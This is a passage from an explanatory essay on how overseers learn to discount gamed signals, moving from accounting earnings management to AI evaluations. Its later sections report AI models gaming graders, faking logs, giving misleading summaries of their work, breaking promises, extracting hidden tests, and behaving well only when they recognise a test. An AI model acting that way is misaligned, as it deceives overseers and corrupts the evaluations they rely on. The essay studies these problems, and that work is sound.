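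Returns on published strategies can also decline because they were partly flukes. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* (2021) finds that performance drops very quickly around publication, possibly too fast for an inflow of new money to explain. But *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) estimates that publication bias accounts for only about 12 percentage points of a 50% decline. The accrual anomaly was probably not a fluke, because it continued for a decade after Sloan's data ended.

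Learning and arbitrage are hard to separate in a market. A few investors who understand accruals, and have enough money to profit from the error, can correct the price while everyone else keeps misreading the accounts. A corrected price therefore doesn't show that the typical investor learned anything.

### Is the anomaly gone?

The accrual strategy's return has nearly disappeared among larger companies. Chen and Welch's estimate of 0.06% a month is less than 1% a year, and even small trading costs would wipe it out. Elsewhere, whether the return has survived depends on how researchers measure accruals. A strategy using Mohanram's broader measure still earned 6.2% a year after 2002, and the strategy seemed to work again in 2008, although the financial crisis may have been responsible. Resutek and Lewellen studied nontransaction accruals, such as depreciation and write-downs, which don't come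 from a transaction with anyone outside the company. A strategy based on these earned 0.71% a month from 1972 to 2010 and was still profitable at the end of that period, when returns on other accrual strategies had declined.

Alternatively, investors may never have made a mistake. According to Alpha Architect, Penman and Zhu argue in a June 2026 paper that high-accrual stocks protect investors in bad markets, so investors accept lower returns on them, much as people pay for insurance. Once Penman and Zhu adjust for this protection, the unexplained returns from 1982 to 2022 are close to zero. But this doesn't easily explain why, as Keskek found, the low returns faded first at the companies that institutions owned.

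The market for new stock also shows signs of an earlier improvement. Teoh and colleagues found that companies with high discretionary accruals did badly after an offering. Ikram found that a company's own discretionary accruals predicted poor returns more strongly for offerings in 1975–1989 than for those in 1990–2004. Teoh's studies came out in 1998, midway through the later period, so investors may have started to adjust before the studies appeared.

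### The reward for meeting forecasts

Analysts' forecasts give managers a precise number to aim for. In *The Rewards to Meeting or Beating Earnings Expectations* (2002), Bartov, Givoly and Hayn studied American companies from 1983 to 1997. They compared companies whose profits had turned out equally well relative to forecasts made early in the quarter. Those that met or beat the final forecast had returns about 3% higher over the quarter than those that missed it. The reward persisted, but was somewhat smaller, when a company had probably reached the number by managing its earnings or by talking the forecast down.

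That reward shrank after the scandals. Koh, Matsumoto and Rajgopal (2008), in *Meeting or Beating Analyst Expectations in the Post-Scandals World*, found that the premium for meeting or just beating a forecast disappeared, and the premium for beating it by more fell. Keung, Lin and Shih (2010), in *Does the Stock Market See a Zero or Small Positive Earnings Surprise as a Red Flag?*, found that investors had become more skeptical of surprises between zero and one cent per share, and reacted less to each cent of surprise in that range than in the ranges on either side.

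This is a more precise correction than subtracting the same amount from every company's profit. Suppose analysts forecast earnings of $1.00 a share, and 100 companies report exactly that. Sixty of them really earned it, while the other forty earned 98 cents and added two. The average true profit is then 99.2 cents, so an investor who knows the mix should treat a met forecast as slightly bad news. The investor doesn't need to apply this discount to a company that reports $1.20 if managers can add only a cent or two.

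In this example, investors are right on average, but they underrate the sixty honest companies by 0.8 cents and overrate the others by 1.2. Managers still gain from gaming, though investors' suspicion has reduced the reward from 2 cents to 1.2. A manager who reported 98 cents would get credit for 98, but one who adds two cents and reports 100 gets credit for 99.2.

The cause of investors' suspicion is harder to identify. The scandals showed them how badly accounts could mislead, and the new law came within months of the WorldCom fraud. The law alone would have given investors reason to trust a met forecast more, because it made manipulation riskier. Their growing distrust is therefore better evidence of learning than a fall in manipulation would be. But they may have learned from news of the scandals rather than from years of comparing small surprises with later results.

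### The missing small losses

The third series concerns companies that barely make a profit. If researchers group companies into narrow ranges by profit as a share of market value, the number of companies should change smoothly from one range to the next. If one range contains 80 companies and the range two steps higher contains 120, the range between them should contain about 100. In *Earnings Management to Avoid Earnings Decreases and Losses* (1997), Burgstahler and Dichev found far too few companies just below zero and too many just above it. They estimated that 30–44% of companies with small losses had managed their earnings to report small profits.

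Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson reported in *Evidence that the Zero-Earnings Discontinuity Has Disappeared* (2015) that the gap vanished after Sarbanes-Oxley. This would be strong evidence that manipulation fell if manipulation had caused the gap. But Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek point out in *Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management* (2025) that researchers have never found strong evidence linking the gap to discretionary accruals. Others have argued that the gap arose partly from how Burgstahler and Dichev scaled profits and selected companies.

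Even if companies did stop turning small losses into profits, investors may not have been the reason. Managers may have feared prosecution, or auditors may have become stricter. Investors could have contributed by no longer rewarding tiny profits, but this series is only a count of companies and doesn't measure how investors reacted.

### From accounting choices to business decisions

Managers can also raise profits by changing what the company does, a practice called *real earnings management*. Stein's hidden borrowing is an example. In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008), Cohen, Dey and Lys found that accrual-based earnings management increased from 1987 until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed in 2002, then fell. Real earnings management declined before the law and rose after it.

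Gerakos and colleagues model the difference between the two methods. Suppose a manager wants to add $100 to this year's profit. The manager can assume the firm will collect $100 more of its customers' unpaid bills than is realistic, or cut $100 of useful advertising, which lowers the next year's sales by $110 in one of the paper's examples.

| Change from honest accounts | Optimistic assumption about unpaid bills | Cut in advertising |
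|---|---|---|
| This year's profit | +$100 | +$100 |
| This year's cash | None | +$100 |
| Next year's profit | −$100 | −$110 |
| Next year's cash | None | −$110 |

The advertising cut leaves no gap between profit and cash for investors to notice. It also makes the company $10 poorer over the two years, while the accounting trick only moves profit from one year to the other. If investors or regulators make the accounting trick harder and managers cut advertising instead, the accounts may look cleaner while the company does worse.

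The evidence for such a switch has a weakness. Researchers usually measure real earnings management much as they measure discretionary accruals, by estimating normal spending, production costs and cash flow for that kind of company and treating any difference as suspicious. A company that cuts advertising because customers have stopped responding to it will look like a manipulator. Gerakos and colleagues warn that comparisons between the two methods also depend on how well each is measured. If the measure of accruals misses more manipulation than the measure of real decisions does, for instance, accounting tricks will seem less important than they are.

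Gerakos and colleagues instead used the pattern in the table. Inflated accruals should lower the accrual part of the next year's profit, while real earnings management should mainly lower the cash part. They examined companies whose annual profit rose slightly although their sales did not grow, and estimated that 65% of the managed earnings came from accruals and 35% from real decisions. Among companies that just met or beat a fourth-quarter forecast, they found evidence only of managed accruals. This makes sense because a manager who discovers a shortfall in the last weeks of a quarter has little time to change the business but can still change an estimate.

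These figures don't contradict a shift after 2002, since Gerakos and colleagues do not compare the years before and after the law. But the figures suggest that firms have used real decisions in addition to accounting tricks rather than in place of them.

Analysts' cash flow forecasts, like the law, can push managers from one method to another. *The Effect of Cash Flow Forecasts on Accrual Quality and Benchmark Beating* (McInnis and Collins, 2011) compared companies before and after analysts began forecasting their cash flow, alongside similar companies without such forecasts. Once the forecasts made accruals easier to check, companies manipulated accruals less and met their earnings targets less often. They also relied more on real business decisions and on guiding analysts toward forecasts they could meet. Analysts started forecasting cash flow at different times for different companies,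 so a single national law is a less likely explanation for these changes.

Koh and colleagues found a similar change after the scandals, but in their study managers relied less on accruals to meet forecasts and more on guidance. If a company expects to earn $1.00 and analysts forecast $1.05, it can use accruals to report five more cents, or use guidance to persuade analysts to lower their forecast to $1.00. Guidance leaves no trace in the accounts, so an investor who studies only accruals will miss it.

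### Writing for machines

Investors increasingly use software to read company reports, and companies have also adapted their reports to this. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) counted automated downloads of annual and quarterly reports from the SEC's website. These rose from about 360,000 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016. Companies whose reports had more automated downloads produced files that software could process more easily, and they used fewer words that software would count as negative.

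The timing is unusually good evidence that the overseer's method caused the change. Early programs often relied on a general list of negative words compiled at Harvard. In 2011, the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list designed for company reports, because many words that sound bad in ordinary English, such as "liability", are neutral in accounting. After the new list came out, companies with many machine readers cut back on its words relative to those on the Harvard list. A general improvement in business would have reduced both, and Sarbanes-Oxley was already nine years old, so neither can explain the change.

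Cao and colleagues also found that the effect was stronger at companies that needed to raise money, which had more to gain from rewording, and weaker at those at greater risk of being sued, which had more to lose. Some of this adaptation may be harmless or even helpful, since a file that software can read accurately gives investors better information. But when a company replaces a negative word and reports the same news, the measured tone improves even though the business hasn't. Investors who relied on the 2011 list would have had to work out which reports had become more positive because of such rewording.

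### Did gaming become harmless or move elsewhere?

Investors and firms both adapted, though on different signals. Investors largely stopped overpaying for accruals in larger companies, which made their estimates more accurate on average and improved their comparisons between companies. They did this even though companies had not become fully honest, since Keskek found that accruals still predicted weaker future profits. This is the best evidence in the record that overseers can learn the right discount. But investors learned under favorable conditions, with decades of data, ground truth every year and a profit for anyone who spotted the error.

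The evidence that companies switched from one kind of gaming to another is strongest where a new way of checking them arrived at a known time. Cash flow forecasts led companies to shift their gaming toward real business decisions and guidance, and a published word list led them to choose different words. Investors then had to start learning again about a different kind of gaming, which the theorems on retraining don't cover. Their success with accruals probably helped them little with the spending cuts that Kothari and colleagues linked to poor returns after stock offerings.

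However, companies probably did not fully replace accounting tricks with other methods. If they had, those with new cash flow forecasts would have met their targets as often as before, but McInnis and Collins found that they met them less often. Total gaming may therefore have fallen, but the harm may not have, because gaining a dollar of profit by cutting useful spending costs a company more than moving a dollar between years in its accounts.

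## What does a good result show about an AI that knows it is being judged?

Investors who study accruals know roughly what managers want, which is for reported profit to look better. The overseer of an AI system may not know even roughly what the system wants. A system that behaves well in a safety test might behave well everywhere, or only where someone is checking. Volkswagen, for example, sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut emissions only during them.

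### The evaluation game

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses the Volkswagen case to introduce a game between a company and a coding assistant it has built. The assistant is one of two *types*, aligned or misaligned, and the company doesn't know which. On each task the assistant can *comply* by writing secure code or *defect* by writing code with a security flaw. The company runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant for 10,000 real tasks only if it detects no defection.

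An aligned assistant aims to comply. A misaligned one cares only about real tasks, gaining 1 from each one on which it defects and a smaller amount, *u*, from each one on which it complies. It gets 0 if the company doesn't release it. The model doesn't require an AI to have desires, only to act as if it were pursuing these payoffs.

If a misaligned assistant defected at random on 1% of all tasks, 1,000 tests would almost certainly expose it. If the company started at even odds, 1,000 passes would cut the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But an assistant that recognizes tests can comply in all of them and defect afterwards. Aligned and misaligned assistants then both pass, so the company learns nothing from the tests. If the company was already confident enough to release the assistant, neither side gains by changing its behavior, which makes this a pooling equilibrium.

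A separating equilibrium, in which only aligned assistants pass, can't last if the assistants recognize tests. In such an equilibrium, the company would release any assistant that passed, and a misaligned one could pass without giving anything up. For the equilibrium to last, as with Spence's workers, a misaligned assistant would have to lose more by passing than it gains, or be unable to pass.

When the assistant can't tell tests from real tasks, it has to choose one probability of defecting for both. If u is 0, its best choice is to defect on about 1 task in 1,000. It then passes all the tests 37% of the time, and when it does, it adds about 10 security flaws over the 10,000 real tasks.

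### How much does a pass lower the risk?

Suppose one system in ten is misaligned, and aligned systems always pass. If *s* is the share of misaligned systems that pass every test, then the share of passing systems that are misaligned is

risk = 0.1 × s / (0.9 + 0.1 × s)

| Misaligned systems' behavior in tests | Share that pass 20 tests | Risk after 20 passes | Lowest possible risk |
|---|---|---|---|
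| All of them always pass | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Each fails 10% of tests, independently | 12% | 1.3% | Close to 0 |
| Half recognize every test and pass, half always fail | 50% | 5.3% | 5.3% |

In the first row, an overseer who estimates the risk at 10% is right on average, but the test doesn't help tell good systems from bad. In the last row, the first test removes every system that testing can remove, so the other 19 remove no more.

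Overseers rarely know which row applies, and this uncertainty limits how far passing tests can lower the risk. If there is a 20% chance that a misaligned system would recognize every test, the risk stays above about 2.2% no matter how many tests the system passes. The second row also holds only if the tests are independent. Twenty versions of one scenario may amount to a single test, because a system that handles one version well will probably handle them all. If 10% of misaligned systems fail the whole set and the rest pass it, the risk after 20 passes is still 9.1%.

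### Making tests look like real use

One way to stop a system from behaving well only in tests is to make the tests indistinguishable from real use. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, work out what this could achieve. The overseer runs many copies of a system, each starting with the same memory, on tasks that look alike. No copy can tell whether it has been tested before or whether its current task is real, a condition game theorists call *imperfect recall*.

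A misaligned system then can't limit its bad behavior to real use. If it sometimes defects, it may do so in a test and get caught, which Chen and colleagues call the *screening* effect. If it complies often enough to pass, it will also comply often in real use, which they call the *disciplining* effect. Which effect matters more depends on u. The figures below follow from the formula in Kovařík and colleagues' paper, for 20 tests and the same one-in-ten starting risk.

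| Value of complying on a real task (u) | How often a misaligned system complies | Chance that it passes all 20 tests | Risk after a pass | Chance that the next real task goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 76% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| 0 | 95% | 38% | 4.0% | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 100% | 10% | 0% |

In the top row, a misaligned system would rather stay unreleased than do honest work, so it defects often and rarely survives the tests. Chen and colleagues assume this case in their main results and prove that screening becomes nearly perfect as the number of tests grows. In the bottom row, the system values release enough to comply every time, so the overseer learns nothing about its type. This does no harm as long as the system can't tell real tasks from tests.

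An overseer might want to release a system it knows to be misaligned. With u at −0.25, such a system is willing to comply up to 80% of the time in return for release. At that rate, an overseer that gains 2 from each good action and loses 1 from each bad one would gain an average of 1.4 per task. But if the overseer would release the system anyway, the system has no reason to comply. The overseer has to commit to rejecting systems that fail too many tests, even when releasing them would be worthwhile. Without that commitment, it can screen out misaligned systems but can't benefit from getting them to comply.

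Commitment matters much more when the system remembers its earlier tests. The overseer can still prevent it from knowing which task is real by choosing the number of tests at random. Suppose the real task is equally likely to come at any of 100 positions. A misaligned system does best to defect at once, and the overseer catches it 99% of the time. This works only if the overseer is willing to release an untested system 1% of the time. A worried overseer would run another test instead, and a system that expected this would wait to defect. Chen and colleagues prove that without commitment, testing a system with full memory is never better than deciding from the starting risk alone.

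### What realistic tests can miss

Chen and colleagues show that screening can still work when an AI has clues about which tasks are real, provided that every clue also appears in tests at some minimum rate. A clue that appears only in real use breaks the scheme. If 1% of real tasks contain proof that they are real, a misaligned assistant can comply on everything else, pass any number of tests, and still defect on about 100 of 10,000 real tasks. HP did something similar with a firmware update that made its printers reject other companies' ink cartridges. It set the change to take effect only several months later, so the printers accepted those cartridges during testing.

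A clue that appears only in tests is less dangerous. The system complies when it sees the clue, and a task without the clue is more likely to be real. If real tasks seldom contain signs that they are real, the system's best chance is to defect whenever the test clue is missing. Some of those tasks will be tests, so running more tests can help to catch it.

The overseer must also be able to recognize bad behavior. Kovařík and colleagues consider an assistant that can do harm in a way no evaluator would notice. It can pursue its own aims and still pass, so even perfectly realistic tests cannot expose it. Chen and colleagues add that the overseer must be able to simulate the task convincingly and judge the result. A mathematical proof may be easy to check, but many of the most valuable jobs involve long projects that are hard to simulate and grade.

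### Can current models recognize tests?

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, where chance is 50%. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones, and all three companies have since released stronger models. The result is an average, so it doesn't show how often a real task contains unmistakable proof that it is real, which a patient misaligned system would need.

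It also doesn't show what models do with the knowledge. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness they measure. The evidence on behavior is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did otherwise. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Schoen and colleagues in which reasoning about being tested made models less likely to act covertly, and removing that reasoning could make covert actions more common. Some good results in those tests therefore depended on the models recognizing that they were being tested.

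Evaluators already treat this as a practical problem. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a check that compares how often a model mentions being tested during safety tests with how often it does so in real use. For Beam, the rates were similar except in tests of whether the model could be talked out of its safety rules. The similar rates are only partly reassuring, since a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

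A model's suspicion that it is being tested is also less of a problem if real tasks make it equally suspicious. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that a high-stakes task may look like a test wherever it appears. If a model meets the same kinds of task in real use, it will be just as suspicious there, so its behavior in the test is still a reasonable guide to its behavior in use.

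### Do models act on what they believe about graders?

A more direct approach is to change what a model believes about its graders and see whether its behavior changes. Researchers asked DeepSeek v4 Pro to make a web dashboard draw its charts in under 150 milliseconds without changing how they looked. The automatic test for speed and appearance was broken, and the instructions mentioned this. If the model missed the target, it was supposed to leave its work as a draft.

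In 2 of 77 runs, the model met the target by spoiling the charts, noted that the automatic checks would not catch this, and submitted the work as finished. The researchers repeatedly replayed one of these runs from just before the decision. The cheating stopped when they added a notice that the test was working again. A notice that the test was still broken had little effect, so a reminder of the test alone did not explain the change.

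The researchers also asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to find a secret number from unreliable hints. The rules forbade looking the number up, but the model could open the file that contained it.

| What the model expected graders to check | Runs with cheating | What the cheating runs did |
|---|---|---|
| Only the final answer | 41 of 98 | |
| The answer and a log of its guesses | 45 of 94 | 26 of 45 faked entries in the log |
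| The answer and a written summary of its method | 50 of 89 | 46 of 50 gave a misleading summary |

Adding a check did not reduce cheating in either case. In many runs, the model falsified the new evidence too. An overseer who read the log and concluded the answer was honest would have trusted a second gamed signal because it agreed with the first. But cheating fell substantially when the prompt said a grader would review every command, which would have revealed that the model had opened the file.

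Some of the cheating had little to do with avoiding detection. In another version of the dashboard task, the timer was unreliable, and DeepSeek v4 Pro often reasoned that its code would meet the target on a quieter computer. It submitted the code in 73 of 96 replays. When it was told that the official test was working again, it did so in 55 of 57, often reasoning that it could try again if the test failed. The researchers describe this as self-delusion. A model that behaves this way will fail a good test rather than game it, so its results are easier to interpret.

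Training could also give a model a habit that involves no thought about graders. In one dashboard run, DeepSeek v4 Pro reported timings it had never measured, and it did so again in 38 of 100 replays. Its written reasoning contained no plan to deceive. If training had rewarded confident reports, the model might produce them automatically. But written reasoning can leave out part of what drives a model's behavior, so the absence of a plan is weak evidence of habit.

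*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests whether a model's behavior comes from habit or from *reward-seeking*, which the researchers define as adjusting behavior to what the model believes a grader rewards. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy learned that graders reward finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other learned the reverse. A habit that doesn't depend on these beliefs would be the same in both copies.

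Højmark and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training and were saved at different points in its training. The models had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that they needed to finish a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when graders rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when graders rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
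| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version looks more honest than the early one when it believes graders reward honesty, and much less honest when it believes they don't. An overseer who tested the model's honesty only when it expected honesty to be rewarded would see the 9% and might conclude that training had improved the model.

Reward hacking seems to strengthen this tendency. In a test of coding style, Højmark and colleagues measured how far a model's choices moved toward the grader's supposed preference. The shift was 33 percentage points for the ordinary GPT-OSS-120B and 86 for a copy that had learned to cheat on coding tests. The same comparison for Kimi K2.5 showed a smaller increase, from 2 points to 15.

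These results come mostly from short tasks, and the trend over training comes from a single run of one model family. Later versions might also have learned the content of the invented documents better, although Højmark and colleagues checked this and did not think it explained the change. They taught the beliefs through training because models can recognize a simpler test. When they put the grader's preference in the prompt instead, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and followed the user.

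Current models therefore fit the evaluation game only partly. Their behavior can depend on who is checking and how well, so a good result can be misleading. But the game's misaligned assistant passes tests so that it can act differently after release, while the models in these experiments often cheated within the task to get a good grade. Whether a task is real matters less to such a model's behavior than whether anyone will check the work. The broken dashboard test exposed DeepSeek v4 Pro because the work seemed unchecked, although the researchers were checking it.

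### Why would a well-meaning assistant hide information?

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that a system that hides information from its overseer is not necessarily misaligned. They study an assistant that shares all of a person's goals but may not know exactly what the person prefers. The assistant *interferes with observations* if it takes an action that gives the person less information than an otherwise equivalent action would have.

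In one example, a person asks a computer for a list of versions of a program. Only some work with the other software on the machine, and only an assistant knows which. The assistant can't send the person a message, but it can remove versions from the list. Suppose two of six versions work. A person choosing at random from the full list would succeed a third of the time. If the assistant hides the four that don't work, the person always succeeds.

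A person who knew the assistant's rule for hiding items would learn more from the short list than from the full one, although someone who saw only this one action would see an assistant suppressing information. Emmons and colleagues prove that when both sides play as well as possible, the assistant never needs a rule that leaves the person less informed overall. If it can also communicate freely, it doesn't need to hide items, since it can name the versions that work. In practice, though, messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

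The assistant may also interfere to learn what the person wants. Suppose someone has a strong preference between two types of computer, but only one type is available today. The assistant can present one of today's machines as the other type, observe which the person chooses, and use that choice in later decisions. The deception is unnecessary if the person can state the preference.

People's mistakes can also give an assistant a reason to withhold information. Suppose one of two settings is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary shows only which setting is better. In the paper's model, people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value. With the manual, they choose well when the better setting is worth 7 but often err when it is worth 1, and they gain 3.86 on average. With the summary,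 they treat the better setting as worth 4 every time and gain 3.93 on average. The assistant therefore does slightly better by withholding the manual, even though everything it knows is in the manual.

Interference can still be evidence of bad aims. If half of misaligned systems would hide a certain record and only 5% of aligned ones would, finding it hidden raises a 10% chance that the system is misaligned to about 53%. Innocent interference is more common in some situations than others. Emmons and colleagues also describe an assistant that installs software on a machine where error messages are switched off. The assistant knows nothing that the person doesn't, and the person will use what they see to decide whether to run an experiment. The best assistant switches the messages back on, even though they may reveal that its installation failed. An assistant that turned off error messages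 in that situation would be much harder to excuse than one that shortened a list.

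## Can evaluators correct AI test scores for gaming?

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. Its estimate was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Evaluators have corrected scores fairly well when the gaming is visible, as when a model pads its answers. In this case, METR could see much of the cheating but couldn't tell what the model would have achieved without it.

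### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length of a task is the time it takes a skilled person. Evaluators run the model on many tasks and fit a curve to the results, which we can write as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and s measures how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. If s is 1 and the horizon is 8 hours, the model completes 80% of 2-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

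A strong model passes nearly all the short tasks, so its estimated horizon depends mostly on a few long ones. The task set METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person 8 hours or more. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. It had also revised or dropped tasks with unclear instructions, faulty scoring or easy opportunities to cheat, but GPT-5.6 Sol still found ways to cheat.

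### Three ways to score a cheating attempt

METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test or used a strategy that the task did not allow. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR then calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

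| Cheating attempts count as | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | What this assumes about honest ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model would have failed all of these tasks |
| Nothing (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | It would have done as well as in its other attempts at similar tasks |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range | It would have completed all of these tasks |

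To see why the choice matters so much, suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It completes three and fails three without cheating, and cheats on the other four. If s is 1, the estimated horizon is 16 hours times the number of successes divided by the number of failures.

| Cheating attempts count as | Successes | Failures | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 3 | 7 | 6.9 hours |
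| Nothing (discarded) | 3 | 3 | 16 hours |
| Successes | 7 | 3 | 37 hours |

The model's true horizon would be 10.7 hours if it could have completed one of the four tasks honestly, and 24 hours if it could have completed three. Evaluators usually can't tell from a record of it cheating whether it could have completed the task honestly, because the model stopped trying to solve it.

Counting cheating as failure is METR's standard method. It removes the reward for any cheating METR detects, but it underrates a model that takes a shortcut through a task it could have done honestly. Discarding the attempts overrates a model that cheats mainly when it is stuck, because the remaining attempts are the ones that were going well. It also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval's upper bound is nearly 900 times its lower bound. Counting cheating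 as success measures what the model can achieve by any means. That is useful to someone worried about break-ins, but it is a poor measure of programming skill.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a much larger gap than other known errors in the method would produce. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, recalculated the horizons to allow for errors in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

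METR relied instead on other test scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress, which led it to believe that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of existing models. This fits the lowest estimate, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR's conclusion is reasonable, but a trend is weak evidence about whether a particular model has broken the trend, which is one of the main things evaluators want to know. In November, METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), described AI R&D-relevant capabilities as getting harder to measure.

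Evaluators can rarely check the three treatments against a more accurate score, but Cursor's rerun of SWE-bench Pro provides one. Claude Opus 4.8 Max scored 73.0% in the rerun. Discarding the attempts with retrieved fixes would have given it about 71%, while counting them as successes or as failures would have been much further off. Discarding may not work as well on METR's tests, because METR had no honest attempts on some of the tasks that mattered most, whereas Cursor still had hundreds of attempts without a retrieved fix.

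### Correcting for length and style

Evaluators have had more success with chat models, where a common form of gaming is to write longer answers. In AlpacaEval, a test from Stanford researchers, an AI judge chooses between a model's answer and a baseline model's answer to the same instruction. The judge tends to prefer longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, used a regression to estimate how much of each model's success came from length:

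log-odds of winning = quality gap + length effect × difference in length + effect of the instruction

The odds of winning are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. Once the regression has estimated each effect, the evaluator sets the difference in length to zero and recalculates the win rate. Suppose a model wins 60% of the time, which is log-odds of about 0.41, and its extra length raised the log-odds by 0.50. Without the extra length, the log-odds would be −0.09 and the win rate about 48%.

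Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling a version of GPT-4 to be brief or wordy. Its uncorrected win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on the instruction, while its corrected rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also brought AlpacaEval's rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

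Chatbot Arena had a similar problem, because people also like long and neatly formatted answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Does Style Matter?*, added length, headings, bold text and lists to the formula that turns votes into rankings. Length had by far the largest effect. In the adjusted rankings, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

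This correction is easier than METR's because an evaluator can count the words in every answer without error. Each model also writes both long and short answers, so the evaluator can estimate how the judge responds to length. In the terms of Frankel and Kartik's model, the overseer can see how much each agent has inflated its signal and subtract that amount. An evaluator has nothing similar to measure in a cheating attempt on a coding task, because there is no version of the same attempt in which the model cheated a bit less.

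Some questions need long answers, though, and the regression also removes any real quality that comes with the extra words. It estimates which model would win if the answers were equally long, which may not be what a user wants to know.

The corrections also cover only the features that someone thought to include. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which wrote long answers full of emojis, reached second place on Chatbot Arena. Controlling for style lowered it only to fifth. The version that Meta released to the public later ranked 32nd. Because the two versions were different models, gaming doesn't explain the whole gap, but the style correction had given little sign that the gap would be so large. The site has since made the style-controlled ranking its default.

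AlpacaEval fared worse against a deliberate attack. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, built a "model" that gave the same answer to every instruction. The answer contained text designed to confuse the AI judge, and the "model" achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. The regression adjusted for length as intended, but the attack didn't depend on length.

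Developers can also game a ranking by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. Some of a score chosen this way will be luck, and evaluators can't tell from a list of style features how many versions the developer tried.

### What should count as cheating?

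Evaluators have to define cheating before they can correct for it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), which has urged evaluators to search their records for cheating and share what they find, defines it by the evaluator's intent. Whether the model broke a written rule or understood that it was doing something wrong matters for other purposes, but it doesn't affect whether the test measured what it was supposed to. NIST also notes that loopholes make comparisons unfair because they penalize models that follow the intended meaning of the instructions.

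In one of NIST's examples, GPT-4o had to take down a server by exploiting a particular software flaw. It passed by sending the server an endless stream of random data instead, which made the server stop responding. An attacker might be happy with that result, but the evaluator wanted to know whether the model could exploit the flaw, and the pass didn't show that it could.

In late 2025, NIST used an AI tool to search its old test records for gaming and had people confirm each successful case. It divided the cases into *solution contamination*, in which the model finds information it wouldn't have in real life, and *grader gaming*, in which the model satisfies the automatic grader without doing the task.

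| Test | What the model did | Detected cases |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Wrote code that passed the tests but didn't properly fix the bug | o4-mini 5, four other models none |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Looked up a newer version of the code | o3 2, four other models none |
| Cybench, 40 tasks with repeated attempts | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | GPT-5 3, o3 1, other models none |

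Removing o4-mini's five cases would lower its SWE-bench score by 1 percentage point, so it hardly matters how the evaluator scores those attempts. The tool could have missed cases, and these were older models, but METR's result seven months later was strikingly different. NIST had said the challenge of cheating might grow as models became better at finding new ways to do it.

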